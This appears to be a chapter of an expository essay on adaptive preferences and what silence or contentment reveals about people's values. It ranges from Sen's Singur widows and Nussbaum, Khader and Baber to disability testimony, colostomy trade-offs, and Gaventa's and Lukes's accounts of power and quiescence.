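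Who answers a survey can badly distort its results. After the same famine, another investigator asked people at relief kitchens which of their relatives had died, and concluded that the famine had killed more men than women. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains the likely error. Most of the people at the kitchens were women, and a woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, if only because she has a husband. More complete records suggest that the ratio of male to female deaths was about the same as in ordinary years.

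Finally, the widows may really have been healthier than the widowers. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that about 55% of Indian women over sixty are widowed, compared with about 15% of men that age, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If many of the widows at Singur were young, and if the healthier widowers had already remarried, the remaining widowers would have been older and sicker. Sen's main evidence against this is that Indian women died at higher rates than men while reporting no more illness, and sometimes much less. But he gives that pattern only for ages up to 35 or 40, and many widows are older. Adapted standards still seem a likelier explanation than good health, because a difference in age would be unlikely to remove nearly all of one group's complaints.

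### Telling the explanations apart

A medical examination of both groups, or a record of who died in the following years, would test the fourth explanation directly. *Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India* uses such records, linking what 82,607 adults reported in 2004–05 to whether they were alive in 2011–12. Widowed people who had reported an illness were more likely to have died than married people who had. The puzzle at Singur calls for comparing widows and widowers who had reported no illness. If the widows died sooner than widowers of the same age, they had more unreported illness.

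Investigators could also ask about behavior, such as days spent in bed. India's early national surveys counted people as ill if they had spent at least a day in bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, while later surveys count any departure from well-being. A widow who denies being in indifferent health may still report four days in bed. But a woman who has to cook even with a fever may never go to bed, so this measure is also biased.

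Anchoring vignettes deal with differences in respondents' standards. The investigator describes some strangers and asks each respondent to rate the strangers' health, and then her own, on the same scale, say from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One stranger might be Mala, who has a fever twice a month and can't fetch water on those days. Another might be Rani, who gets out of breath on the way to the well but does all her work.

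| | Rating of Mala | Rating of Rani | Rating of self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Widower | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The widow rates her health 4 and he rates his 3, but she puts herself level with Mala and he puts himself level with Rani. Compared with the same two strangers, she is in worse health than he is. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues used vignettes in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but adjusting for how they rated the vignettes reversed the order.

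The method needs two assumptions. Both respondents have to understand the descriptions in the same way, and each has to apply the same standard to herself as to the strangers. A norm against complaint breaks the second. A widow who may not complain about herself might freely say that Mala is in a bad way, give her a 2, and still give herself a 4. The vignettes would then make her look healthy. Nor can they distinguish adapted standards from lack of knowledge, since in both cases she would rate Mala too high. It takes several kinds of evidence to separate all four explanations:

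| Explanation | Examination by a doctor | Widows' ratings of strangers | What would change their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted standards | As ill as the widowers, or worse | Higher than the widowers' | A long spell of good health, then a relapse |
| Lack of knowledge | As ill, or worse | Higher | Learning which complaints doctors can treat |
| Norms against complaint | As ill, or worse | About the same | A private interview |
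| Better health | Healthier | About the same | Falling ill |

### Sen on satisfaction and welfare

Sen objected to measuring how well off people are by how satisfied they are, or by how many of their desires they fulfil. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) distinguished two versions of this practice, one of which treats satisfaction itself as the thing worth having. Against this version, he described a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Sen found it incredible that this man could be doing well just because he is satisfied. He agreed that happiness is worth having, but thought other things are too.

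In the other version, satisfaction only measures how much a person values other things. Sen replied that being happy is not a judgement about value, since people can say without contradiction that they still value something but have learned to be happy without it. Desire is closer to valuing, but he argued that it usually results from valuing something, and so does not explain well why the thing has value. Like the fox, people also limit their desires to what seems feasible.

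In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. These include being able to eat properly, avoid preventable illness, read, and appear in public without shame. He also warned that treating the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality can be a serious error.

How strongly the widows' case supports Sen's objection to utilitarianism depends on why they were silent. If their standards or desires had adapted, they might have honestly reported being satisfied, and Sen's objection applies to the utilitarian theory. If they were miserable and afraid to say so, a utilitarian can reply that the fault lay in the questionnaire, not the theory, because a private interview would have recorded their misery. The survey therefore gives a strong reason to distrust what deprived people tell officials, and a weaker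 one to stop measuring welfare by satisfaction.

Sen also thought that acceptance helps to cause the inequality it seems to excuse. He used a model of bargaining from the mathematician John Nash. Suppose a widow and the brother she lives with have 100 rupees a month between them. If they separated, he would have 40 and she would have 10. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible, which here gives him 65 and her 35. Now suppose she counts every rupee he receives as worth half a rupee to her. If he gets $x$, the product becomes

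$$(x-40)\left[(100-x)+\tfrac{1}{2}x-\left(10+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 40\right)\right]=(x-40)\left(70-\tfrac{1}{2}x\right)$$

which is largest at $x=90$. She is left with 10 rupees, as much as she would have had alone. The numbers are invented, and Sen claimed only the direction of the effect: the less weight a person gives to her own well-being, the worse she tends to do.

Her contentment with 10 rupees is no evidence that the division is good for her, because her contentment is part of why she gets so little. It may still be evidence of what she values. Sen distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals for other people. If she has thought about the division and puts her brother's children first, her silence reflects a considered value, though she is still badly off. But Sen also reported that some rural Indian women answer questions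 about their own welfare by describing their family's. An observer can't assume that these women have ever weighed their own welfare against their family's.

### Nussbaum and the brick kiln

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took Sen's argument further. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who had spent much of her life carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The women there did heavier work than the men for lower pay, and only men could be promoted to better jobs. Jayamma did not protest. Nussbaum thought she accepted this as normal and had no sense that anyone was wronging her.

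Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. She judges Jayamma's situation by a list of ten central capabilities, which include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, and control over one's political and material environment. By that standard, Jayamma was treated badly at the kiln, whatever she thought about it. Nussbaum limits the paternalism by asking governments to secure capabilities but leave people free not to use them. But she concedes that her list conflicts with much that women have wanted for themselves, and that many actual lives do not match its ideal of practical reason.

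The list is a standard of what Jayamma is owed, but it can't show what she would value on reflection, such as what she would say about her wages after discussing them for a month. Another of Nussbaum's examples is more relevant to that question. She met malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Afterwards they pressed the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their earlier silence was a poor guide to what they came to value once they knew more and had some hope of getting it.

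### Khader: preferences at odds with flourishing

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), shares Nussbaum's concern but objects to portraying such women as victims of their cultures. Under her definition, which Ann Cudd quotes in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and we believe the person might change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious, and she avoids saying that the bad conditions caused it.

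Two widows might each eat one meal a day, one because her family expects it and the other from religious conviction. The first would eat more in a kinder household, while the second would go on fasting anywhere. If one meal is too little for health, the first two parts of the definition may fit both women, but the third fits only the first widow. That part comes close to a test of considered value, and it makes the diagnosis a prediction that could turn out false. The word "believe" is a weakness in the definition, because an outsider may be too confident that people would come to agree with her. People can also be talked out of preferences they had good reason to hold.

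Khader lists three mistakes outsiders make. First, they assume that what someone chooses from bad options is what she would choose from all options. Second, they treat flourishing as a single quantity and overlook trade-offs between its parts. In Khader's example, a woman risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. Third, they mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one. Disabled people have often accused those who discount their testimony of this mistake.

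Khader argues that women with adaptive preferences still bargain for what they can get, pursuing their own good stubbornly in some matters but not in others. For example, a widow who never mentions her cough may fight hard for her daughter's schooling. Khader therefore wants aid workers and these women to decide together what would count as an improvement, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing.

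Cudd finds the three mistakes illuminating but doubts Khader's definition of adaptive preferences. Khader allows that a rational choice can come from an adaptive preference, and says that outsiders should then change the conditions and leave the preference alone. Cudd asks why anyone should call such a preference adaptive when nothing is wrong with it and the woman has merely chosen under bad conditions. She also objects that Khader concludes that these women are autonomous partly because treating them otherwise would be disrespectful or ineffective.

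### Baber: the best of a bad set of options

Harriet Baber had already made a similar point against Nussbaum in *Adaptive Preference* (2007). She argued that many of the women in the standard examples have not adapted their desires; they would prefer something better and are taking the best they can get. Jayamma could work at the kiln for low pay or lose the work. By staying, she showed that she preferred the low-paid job to no job. Equal pay was not on offer, so her choice doesn't show how she ranked it, and it would be strange if she had turned it down had she been offered it.

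If Baber is right, the inference fails at its first step, from acquiescence to present preference, so we don't need to ask whether Jayamma's preferences are defective. A utilitarian who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences can then also reply to Sen that condemning the kiln doesn't require a list of goods independent of Jayamma's preferences, because earning the men's wages would satisfy her own preferences better.

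This explanation is persuasive about pay and is also the simpler one, so an observer should probably start from it whenever protest is risky or hopeless. It even fits the women of Andhra Pradesh, who may always have wanted clean water and started to demand it when they thought someone might supply it. It could also explain the widows' silence, since a woman who depends on her brother's goodwill may gain nothing by complaining and could lose a lot.

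But someone can want higher pay without seeing any injustice in lower pay, and Nussbaum's claim about Jayamma was partly about whether she saw an injustice. An offer of equal wages would show what Jayamma preferred, but not whether she thought she had a right to equal wages. Baber's argument also doesn't cover someone who turns down a better option when it is really available, as a widow might refuse free treatment because she thinks it wasted on her. How common such refusals are is an empirical question, which the examples in this debate can't settle because philosophers chose them to make a point.

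Experimental philosophers have studied how people outside the debate see such cases. In *Adaptive Preferences*, an empirical investigation of feminist perspectives, people judged a story about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to regard those attitudes as rational and free, and as a reflection of who she was. Some also blamed her. The judgements varied with respondents' gender and politics, but not with the story's cultural setting.

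These answers are closer to Khader's view than to Elster's, since the respondents did not treat adaptation as a failure of reason. But they are evidence about observers, not about women in violent marriages. A woman may endure violence because she has nowhere to go, even though she very much wants to leave. Observers who readily see her endurance as her own attitude may not think to ask whether she has anywhere to go.

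## Disabled people who report good lives

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss contentment that reflects a person's own considered view. Many disabled people say that when they describe their lives as good, outsiders routinely conclude that they are being brave or have forgotten what they are missing.

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% rated their quality of life as good or excellent, though most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. Interviewees explained their ratings, good or bad, in terms of the balance between body, mind and spirit and their relations with other people. The study used semi-structured interviews rather than a population survey, so the percentage is a poor guide to disabled people in general.

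Other researchers have measured what outsiders expect. Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked emergency medical staff to imagine having a spinal cord injury. Only 17% expected an average or better quality of life, but 86% of people with these injuries reported one. In another study, listed by the Independent Living Institute, patients recovering from spinal cord injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, while hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed. Working with disabled people every day evidently doesn't correct the error. In a 2021 survey by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 82% of American doctors said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

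Some of the most surprising reports come from people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and often communicate by moving their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their well-being, 47 (72%) said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. The other 103 either didn't reply or left out the relevant answers, so the share of all 168 members who were happy could be anywhere from 28% to 89%. Those who felt worst may well have been the least likely to reply.

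### Checking the reports

*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a telephone survey that tested whether people with Parkinson's disease exaggerate how well they are doing. Callers told a random half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and told the rest that university researchers were asking local people about their lives. Both groups reported the same high satisfaction. The clinic introduction had made the first group think about their illness, since their answers about life in general tracked their answers about health more closely than the other group's did.

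Answers to general questions about satisfaction also depend on passing moods. To avoid this problem, the same research group gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that prompted them at random moments for a week to record their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) suggest in *It must be awful for them* that patients' and healthy people's ratings may differ because the two groups use the rating scale differently. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a check that resembles the anchoring vignettes for the widows of Singur. People with and without diabetes or emphysema rated life with 26 other problems, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. Patients rated their own illness less harshly than healthy people did, but they didn't use the scale differently for the other problems. They also ranked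 their illness as less bad relative to those problems, and a general shift in the scale can't change the ranking.

None of this shows that people adapt completely. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys that questioned the same people every year to compare 951 of them before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between patients and healthy people, who may have differed from the start. Still, someone who drops from 8 to 7 on a ten-point scale can truthfully say that her life is good, and some of the fall may come from lost wages or inaccessible housing. If disabled people automatically hid their dissatisfaction, the surveys wouldn't have recorded a fall, so Lucas's result is a reason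 to take their good reports seriously.

Several changes can lead a disabled person to report a good life. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who distinguishes three. A paralysed man may find another way to do the same thing, by wheeling himself to the shops. He may revise his expectations, so that half a mile in the country satisfies him where he once wanted ten. Or he may come to value other things, and care more about dinner with his friends than about walking with them. Shakespeare calls the first change adaptation, which is confusing here because the man's preference is the same as before, to get to the shops. Revised expectations are closer to the widows' adapted standards. Only the third change, coming to value other things, could give him an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

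### Barnes on testimony

A critic might say that even a sincere report of this last kind is no evidence that the person's life is good, because people who lose options to disability tend to stop wanting them, however good those options were. A disabled person would then be content whether or not her life was good.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objected that this reasoning would dismiss far too much. A man who left Naples for a job in Aberdeen may not miss the sunshine after ten years. Parents of young children give up most of their free evenings and often say they wouldn't have it otherwise. Losing options shaped both preferences, but hardly anyone concludes that these people are unreliable judges of their own lives. The critic will naturally answer that they haven't lost anything as important as walking or seeing. But the testimony was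 supposed to help settle how much losing those abilities matters. The critic has to assume that disability is bad, and then uses that assumption to dismiss the testimony of the people best placed to dispute it.

Barnes thinks that being disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off, though prejudice and inaccessible buildings often do. She calls this the mere-difference view in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*. Her point about testimony doesn't depend on this view, because someone who thinks blindness is usually a misfortune can still agree that it's circular to discard blind people's reports on that ground.

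The critic may have independent reasons for a low opinion of life with a disability, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities or Khader's idea of basic flourishing. Those reasons can justify starting out sceptical, but the critic should still revise that view in light of the reports. Suppose the critic thinks a person with a certain disability has a 20% chance of a good life. Suppose also that 90% of those with good lives report one, as do 40% of those without, out of pride or adaptation. A good report should then raise the critic's estimate to 36%. The estimate should stay at 20% only if people without good lives report good ones as often as people with good lives do. Nobody has shown that, and it fits poorly with what Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees said their answers depended on.

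Barnes's argument supports some reports better than others. A deaf woman who says she values her life as a deaf person is describing her own values, and an outsider would need a strong reason to contradict her. If she adds that deafness has made her no worse off than she would otherwise have been, she is comparing her life with one she hasn't lived. She could be wrong about that comparison without being confused about her values, and a hearing critic could be wrong about it too, since he hasn't lived that other life either.

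Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, notes that advocates for disabled people sometimes make blanket claims about distortion too. An advocate might say that a paralysed man who calls his life unbearable has merely adjusted to having no decent help at home. Stramondo argues that the two usual accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, both rule out generalizations of either kind. Observers therefore have to look at particular people and their options, which takes longer.

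### Bruckner's test, and whether reflection adapts too

Donald Bruckner offers a way to do this without condemning a preference for its origins. Under his test, which Breakey quotes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to make money from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would do her real harm, regardless of how she came to want to play.

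Suppose a runner loses the use of his legs at thirty and takes up wheelchair basketball. By forty he no longer wishes he could run. If he thought about it, he would probably say that the wish had made him miserable and that he is glad to be rid of it, so his preference passes. Another man of the same age has lived in a nursing home since his injury and says he wouldn't want a flat of his own. His preference fails if he would change his mind on learning that assistants could come to him every morning.

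But the man in the nursing home might not change his mind. After ten years in which the staff decided when he ate and when he went to bed, he may have come to think that people like him need looking after. He relies on that belief when he considers whether he wants a flat, and he endorses staying. If his standards for judging preferences have adapted along with his preferences, Bruckner's test will pass a preference it should reject.

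In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) says he would now make it more explicit that the person must reflect on how the preference formed as well as on its content. That would help if the man had never noticed what the routine did to him. But he might know the cause and not mind, like the bus driver after her forty years in cold flats. Breakey expects endorsement only where the adaptation was accurate and informed, so ignorance of other opportunities would count against it. This helps more, but some of what the man lacks is experience, which a leaflet about home care can't give him. If he tried a flat for six months and then wanted to go back, his preference for the home would be much better evidence of his considered values than it is now.

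A sceptic can rightly say that after six months he will have adapted to the flat, just as the bus driver might adapt to warmth. Further reflection can't remove this problem, because everyone reflects with standards they acquired somewhere, including the sceptic, whose horror of wheelchairs comes from a life spent walking. So the mere possibility that someone's reflection has adapted can't be a reason to discount what disabled people in particular say. An observer needs some sign that it has happened in this case, such as isolation, or dependence on people who benefit from the person's acceptance.

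By that standard, many reports of good lives look strong. Someone who became disabled as an adult can compare her life now with the life she remembers without the disability. She also says her life is good despite hearing from doctors, relatives and strangers that it is dreadful, whereas the widows of Singur faced pressure not to complain. People disabled from birth can't make the same comparison, but they have had to defend their view of their lives against the same doubters.

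### Dorsey and Terlazzo

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that philosophers are wrong to blame adaptation for what is troubling about adaptive preferences, or to revise their theories because of it. Two cases make this plausible. Most children would like to fly and stop wanting to when they learn that they can't, and nobody regrets the change. A girl brought up to serve her brothers may never have wanted anything else. She didn't give up any preference to fit her options, yet her willingness is at least as worrying as that of a woman who once had other hopes. Since this kind of adaptation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a preference to be troubling, something else must explain the trouble. Ignorance and servility are obvious candidates.

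This seems right as an account of why a preference is bad. But adaptation can still be a useful warning to an observer, even if it doesn't explain what is wrong. If the people who stopped wanting something are mostly those who couldn't have it, there is reason to ask what they would say if they could have it, though their answer may be the same.

Rosa Terlazzo adds a complication in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017). Some experiences are transformative: they change what a person cares about so deeply that she couldn't have judged the result beforehand. Terlazzo argues that one and the same adaptive preference can be good for the person who has come through such a change and bad for the person she was before it. Imagine a woman who goes deaf at 25. By 45 she has a husband who signs, a job at a deaf school and no wish to hear. Satisfying the preferences she has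 now may be better for her than giving her what a hearing version of her would have wanted. It may also be true that at 25 a different change, leading to different preferences, would have been better for her. (Barnes would warn against assuming so merely because this one involved deafness.)

If Terlazzo is right, the question "is this preference good for her?" may have two correct answers. The woman's contentment at 45 is good evidence about what suits her at 45, but much weaker evidence about whether a surgeon should have tried to save her hearing twenty years earlier, when the surgeon could not have asked her 45-year-old self.

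### Colostomy patients and the months they would give up

In a colostomy, surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent and others are later reversed. The condition is unusually helpful here because researchers can question people who live with it, people who used to, and people who never have.

Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients had moods similar to those of people without colostomies. The researchers also put a time trade-off to the patients. They asked them to imagine having ten years to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months out of 120. Someone who gives this answer values 120 months with a colostomy as much as 102 months without one, so a month with a colostomy is worth

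$$\frac{120-18}{120}=0.85$$

of a month without. The calculation assumes that she cares equally about each month. If she discounts the future by 5% a year, the months she gives up at the end matter less to her, and the figure rises to about 0.88. Either way, patients whose mood was close to normal would pay a good deal for the change. Many dialysis patients, who also reported normal levels of happiness, would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

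One explanation is that patients overestimate how happy they would be without the condition. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that patients with new disabilities made a similar mistake, expecting their well-being to improve more over time than it did. Fear of an unfamiliar condition can't explain the 18 months, since these patients were already living with theirs, but it may inflate the answers of people who have never had the condition. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that sighted people's answers about what they would sacrifice to avoid blindness measure fear.

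An experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe suggests that mistaken forecasts of happiness don't fully explain why people want to avoid disability either. The researchers asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings about them had faded faster than expected. In earlier work, this exercise had raised people's estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation. But it made no significant difference to how much of their lifespan people would give up, or how much risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. People could expect to be fairly happy with a disability and still very much want to avoid it.

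Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that aren't reflected in their moods, such as the range of activities open to them and the meaning they find in what they do. A man with a colostomy may enjoy his days as much as his neighbour does and still want to swim without planning around the bag. He can be content with the life he has and still be willing to trade, because trading involves comparing that life with another. As Sen argued, people can learn to be happy without something and still value it.

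So a health service that measured only happiness would find little to gain from treating him. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that such a service could also treat a rise in paraplegia as almost harmless. An observer who takes a patient's contentment as proof that he wouldn't want treatment is mistaken about his present preferences, whatever his considered values may be. It would be equally wrong to infer from the 18 months he would give up that he is secretly unhappy. He would keep the other 102 of his 120 months, and nothing in his answer suggests that he finds his life bad.

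Former patients have experienced both lives, but their judgments may not settle the matter. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and their valuations were close to those of people who had never had one.

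This looks like adaptation by Elster's reversal test, because people accept the colostomy while they have it and judge it harshly once they no longer have it. Smith and colleagues suspect that the cause is faulty memory. Former patients may be inferring what those months were like from the same theory the public uses, rather than remembering them. If so, their testimony is little more informative than the public's, despite their experience.

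Former patients may also have had a worse time than permanent patients. Smith and Ubel contacted 107 patients who had recently had a colostomy or a similar operation, and found that life satisfaction rose over time among those whose condition was permanent but not among those whose condition was temporary. Waiting for a reversal seems to get in the way of adapting. Most former patients had been waiting for one, so they might accurately remember a harder life than permanent patients lead. Researchers can't tell from the survey whether this is the case or whether former patients' memories are faulty. To find out, they would have to compare what the same people said before and after the reversal.

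A health service doesn't have to decide which group is right before it offers the surgery. The political philosopher Jessica Begon argues that a preference can be an unreliable guide to what a society owes someone without being irrational or a bad guide to her own interests. Breakey similarly argues that a person's adapted preferences give her good reasons to accept or refuse something for herself, but are a poor basis for deciding which opportunities other people should have. Barnes's position is compatible with this, since in a second paper from the same year she denied that her account of disability would make it permissible to cause disability or withhold treatment (Barnes 2009). The hospital can therefore offer every eligible patient a reversal and believe those who decline it and say they are happy as they are.

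## A mining valley without protest

Colostomy patients had answered questions, but an observer of politics often knows only that nobody is protesting. This was roughly the situation for much of the twentieth century in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. The valley had abundant coal and widespread poverty, and a British-owned company, the American Association, held most of the land. According to Facing South's *In Appalachia*, the company's chairman was a former Lord Mayor of London who controlled some 88 companies, and this one made up half of one percent of his estimated fortune. Residents associated the company with tax evasion, ruined land and lost jobs, but for long periods they seldom challenged it openly.

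In *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published 1980), the political scientist John Gaventa asked why such inequality was met with quiescence, or apparent quiescence, when one might expect upheaval. Looking back on the book, Gaventa (2018) says the answer lay in the valley's history, especially in how companies came to control its land and minerals. On his account, people who challenged the company and lost were less likely to try again, and after enough defeats they stopped thinking of their situation as something to challenge.

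Gaventa drew some of his evidence from comparing different periods. In 1931 and 1932 miners in the surrounding coalfield went on strike, and employers and sheriffs' deputies broke the strike with evictions, blacklists and guns. The strike makes it harder to attribute the later quiet to a fatalistic mountain culture, since miners from the same culture had taken part. Gaventa also compared the valley's miners with miners elsewhere. In 1972 United Mine Workers members voted out their president, Tony Boyle, whom a jury later convicted of ordering a rival's murder. Miners in the valley's district, many of whom relied on the union for pensions and medical care, mostly stayed loyal to him. Residents of the valley also became more active when they became less dependent. In the early 1970s they set up clinics and community organisations with outside help, and some began to contest the low taxes on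 coal land.

These comparisons make it hard to read the earlier silence as approval. It is less clear what residents wanted then, because the organisers who made protest safer also brought new information and new hopes. There may also have been less silence than visitors thought. Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, complains that commentators who came to explain Appalachian support for Donald Trump overlooked widespread resistance in the region, past and present.

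### Lukes's three dimensions of power

The valley study took its framework from a 1974 essay that Lukes (2005) reprints in *Power* with replies to its critics. Suppose some residents want the county to tax coal land at its full value. The company might defeat them in an open vote. Robert Dahl and other political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s measured power by counting who got their way in disputed decisions like this one. Dahl found that different people prevailed on different issues in New Haven, and concluded that no single elite ran the city.

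The company might also keep the proposal from reaching a vote. Officials could leave it off the agenda, or residents could drop it because they expected to lose their homes if they pursued it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added this second dimension. Here the residents still have a grievance, and a researcher can find it by asking around.

In Lukes's third dimension, residents have no grievance. They accept the low taxes because they can't imagine anything else, or because company ownership seems natural to them. Lukes calls this latent conflict, meaning a contradiction between the interests of those who exercise power and the "real interests" of those they exclude. The excluded may not know they have these interests. Lukes takes people's real interests to be what they would choose if they could choose independently of the other side's power. This is close to considered value, though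 someone free of the company's power could still be badly informed.

Bachrach and Baratz would not go this far. They wrote that if everybody appears to acquiesce, a researcher can't determine whether the consensus is genuine, and perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse the problem. Lukes thought evidence could help researchers determine this.

### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

His best example was Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which asked why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally bad pollution. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had US Steel, which had built the city and was responsible for its prosperity.

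As Lukes recounts the study, US Steel hardly had to do anything. People expected it to object, so for a long time nobody raised the matter. When activists eventually did, company executives agreed that air pollution was terrible and took no position on what to do about it. One activist thought an open fight might have accomplished something. Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. The issue also tended to disappear where people were concerned about attracting business. He pointed out that a few firms bear the cost of clean air while the whole city shares the benefits, so the opponents have much more reason to organise than the supporters.

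If Gary's residents kept quiet because they were content with the smoke, East Chicago is hard to explain. Two cities can differ in many ways, but the larger comparison helps. It is less clear that anyone had shaped what Gary's residents wanted. Lukes thinks it more than plausible that people would rather not be poisoned, as long as clean air doesn't mean losing their jobs. That condition matters a great deal in a town with one big employer. A steelworker who hated the smoke but feared for his wages would have kept quiet for the sort of reason Harriet Baber gave for Jayamma's silence at the brick kiln. Lukes places Crenson's study on the borderline between the second and third dimensions of power.

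### The counterfactual test

The claim that power kept people quiet implies that they would have thought or acted differently without it. Lukes accepts that anyone who makes this claim must justify that counterfactual and explain how the powerful prevented the alternative. The counterfactual is easy to justify in an open dispute, because the losers have said what they wanted.

Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, objected that where there is no dispute, the observer decides for herself what people want. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and an outsider can pick the ones that suit her theory. If the workers disagree with her about their interests, she can say that they suffer from false consciousness, and then nothing they do will count as evidence against her theory. Raymond Wolfinger argued that if a theory predicts that people will rebel and they don't, either somebody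 exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. He saw no way to tell which.

Lukes replied that power may be at work even where researchers can't show it, and that they often can show it. They can look at what people do when control relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they get a chance to escape it. In India, lower castes often raised their standing by adopting Brahmin customs, which the caste system in theory forbade. Lukes takes this as evidence against the view that the system rested on a genuine consensus, with even those at the bottom accepting their place. He anticipates the reply that climbing a hierarchy is a way of accepting it. He finds it more telling that Untouchables at various times converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. He grants that evidence of this kind is never conclusive.

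This partly answers Polsby, because the test can count against the theorist. If control relaxes, alternatives appear and people carry on as before, her claim about their real interests loses support. But she can always say that they are not free enough yet, and Lukes doesn't say how free is enough.

More seriously, the test doesn't distinguish the second dimension from the third. People who convert or protest at the first opportunity may have wanted to for years. The quicker they act, the more likely this seems, since people whose wants have adapted should need time to form new ones. So Lukes's examples are fairly good evidence that acquiescence can hide an objection, but they don't show that people had lost the objection and then recovered it.

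### Elster's objection and Lukes's replies

Even if residents really have stopped objecting, it doesn't follow that the company made them stop. Elster objected to this kind of inference. A landowner gains if his tenants believe that his title is sacred, but his gain doesn't explain why they believe it. One would also have to show that he set out to instil the belief and knew how, or that its usefulness to him somehow sustains it. Elster doubted that rulers have much skill at this. He thought that powerless people often arrive at consoling beliefs unaided, as the fox did.

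Lukes later answered by pointing to mechanisms. One comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that Victorian men wanted willing wives as well as obedient ones, and used women's whole education to get them. Another is Pierre Bourdieu's notion of habitus, the dispositions people pick up by growing up in a particular social position. Their condition comes to seem natural, and they don't notice where their desires came from. Lukes also conceded that his essay had been wrong to treat power as something people exercise against the interests of others, since a person can have power and never use it, or use it for someone else's good. He conceded too that he had been wrong to write as if each side had a single set of interests. A miner has an interest in both clean water and a steady wage, so there may be no one thing he really wants.

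Mill's mechanism meets Elster's objection because, on Mill's account, somebody intended the result. Bourdieu's meets it less well. If people acquire their dispositions simply by living where they live, nobody needs to have planned them, which is close to what Elster said. This matters a good deal for blaming the company but less for learning what a resident values, because her acceptance is poor evidence of her values, whether the company taught it to her or she came to it on her own after watching her neighbours' evictions.

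### Scott's hidden transcripts

James Scott, a political scientist who had done fieldwork in a Malaysian rice village, doubted that subordinate people accept their position nearly as often as they seem to. He argued that much of their politics consists of "everyday forms of resistance", such as foot-dragging and hiding what they think. Outsiders overlook this resistance because nobody declares it.

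In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he contrasted the public transcript, the deference that subordinates show to the powerful, with the hidden transcript, the way subordinates talk among themselves. Jokes, gossip and songs express some of the hidden transcript openly but in disguise. The blog post *Thought Provokers* quotes him on the rare moments when someone speaks the hidden transcript "directly and publicly in the teeth of power".

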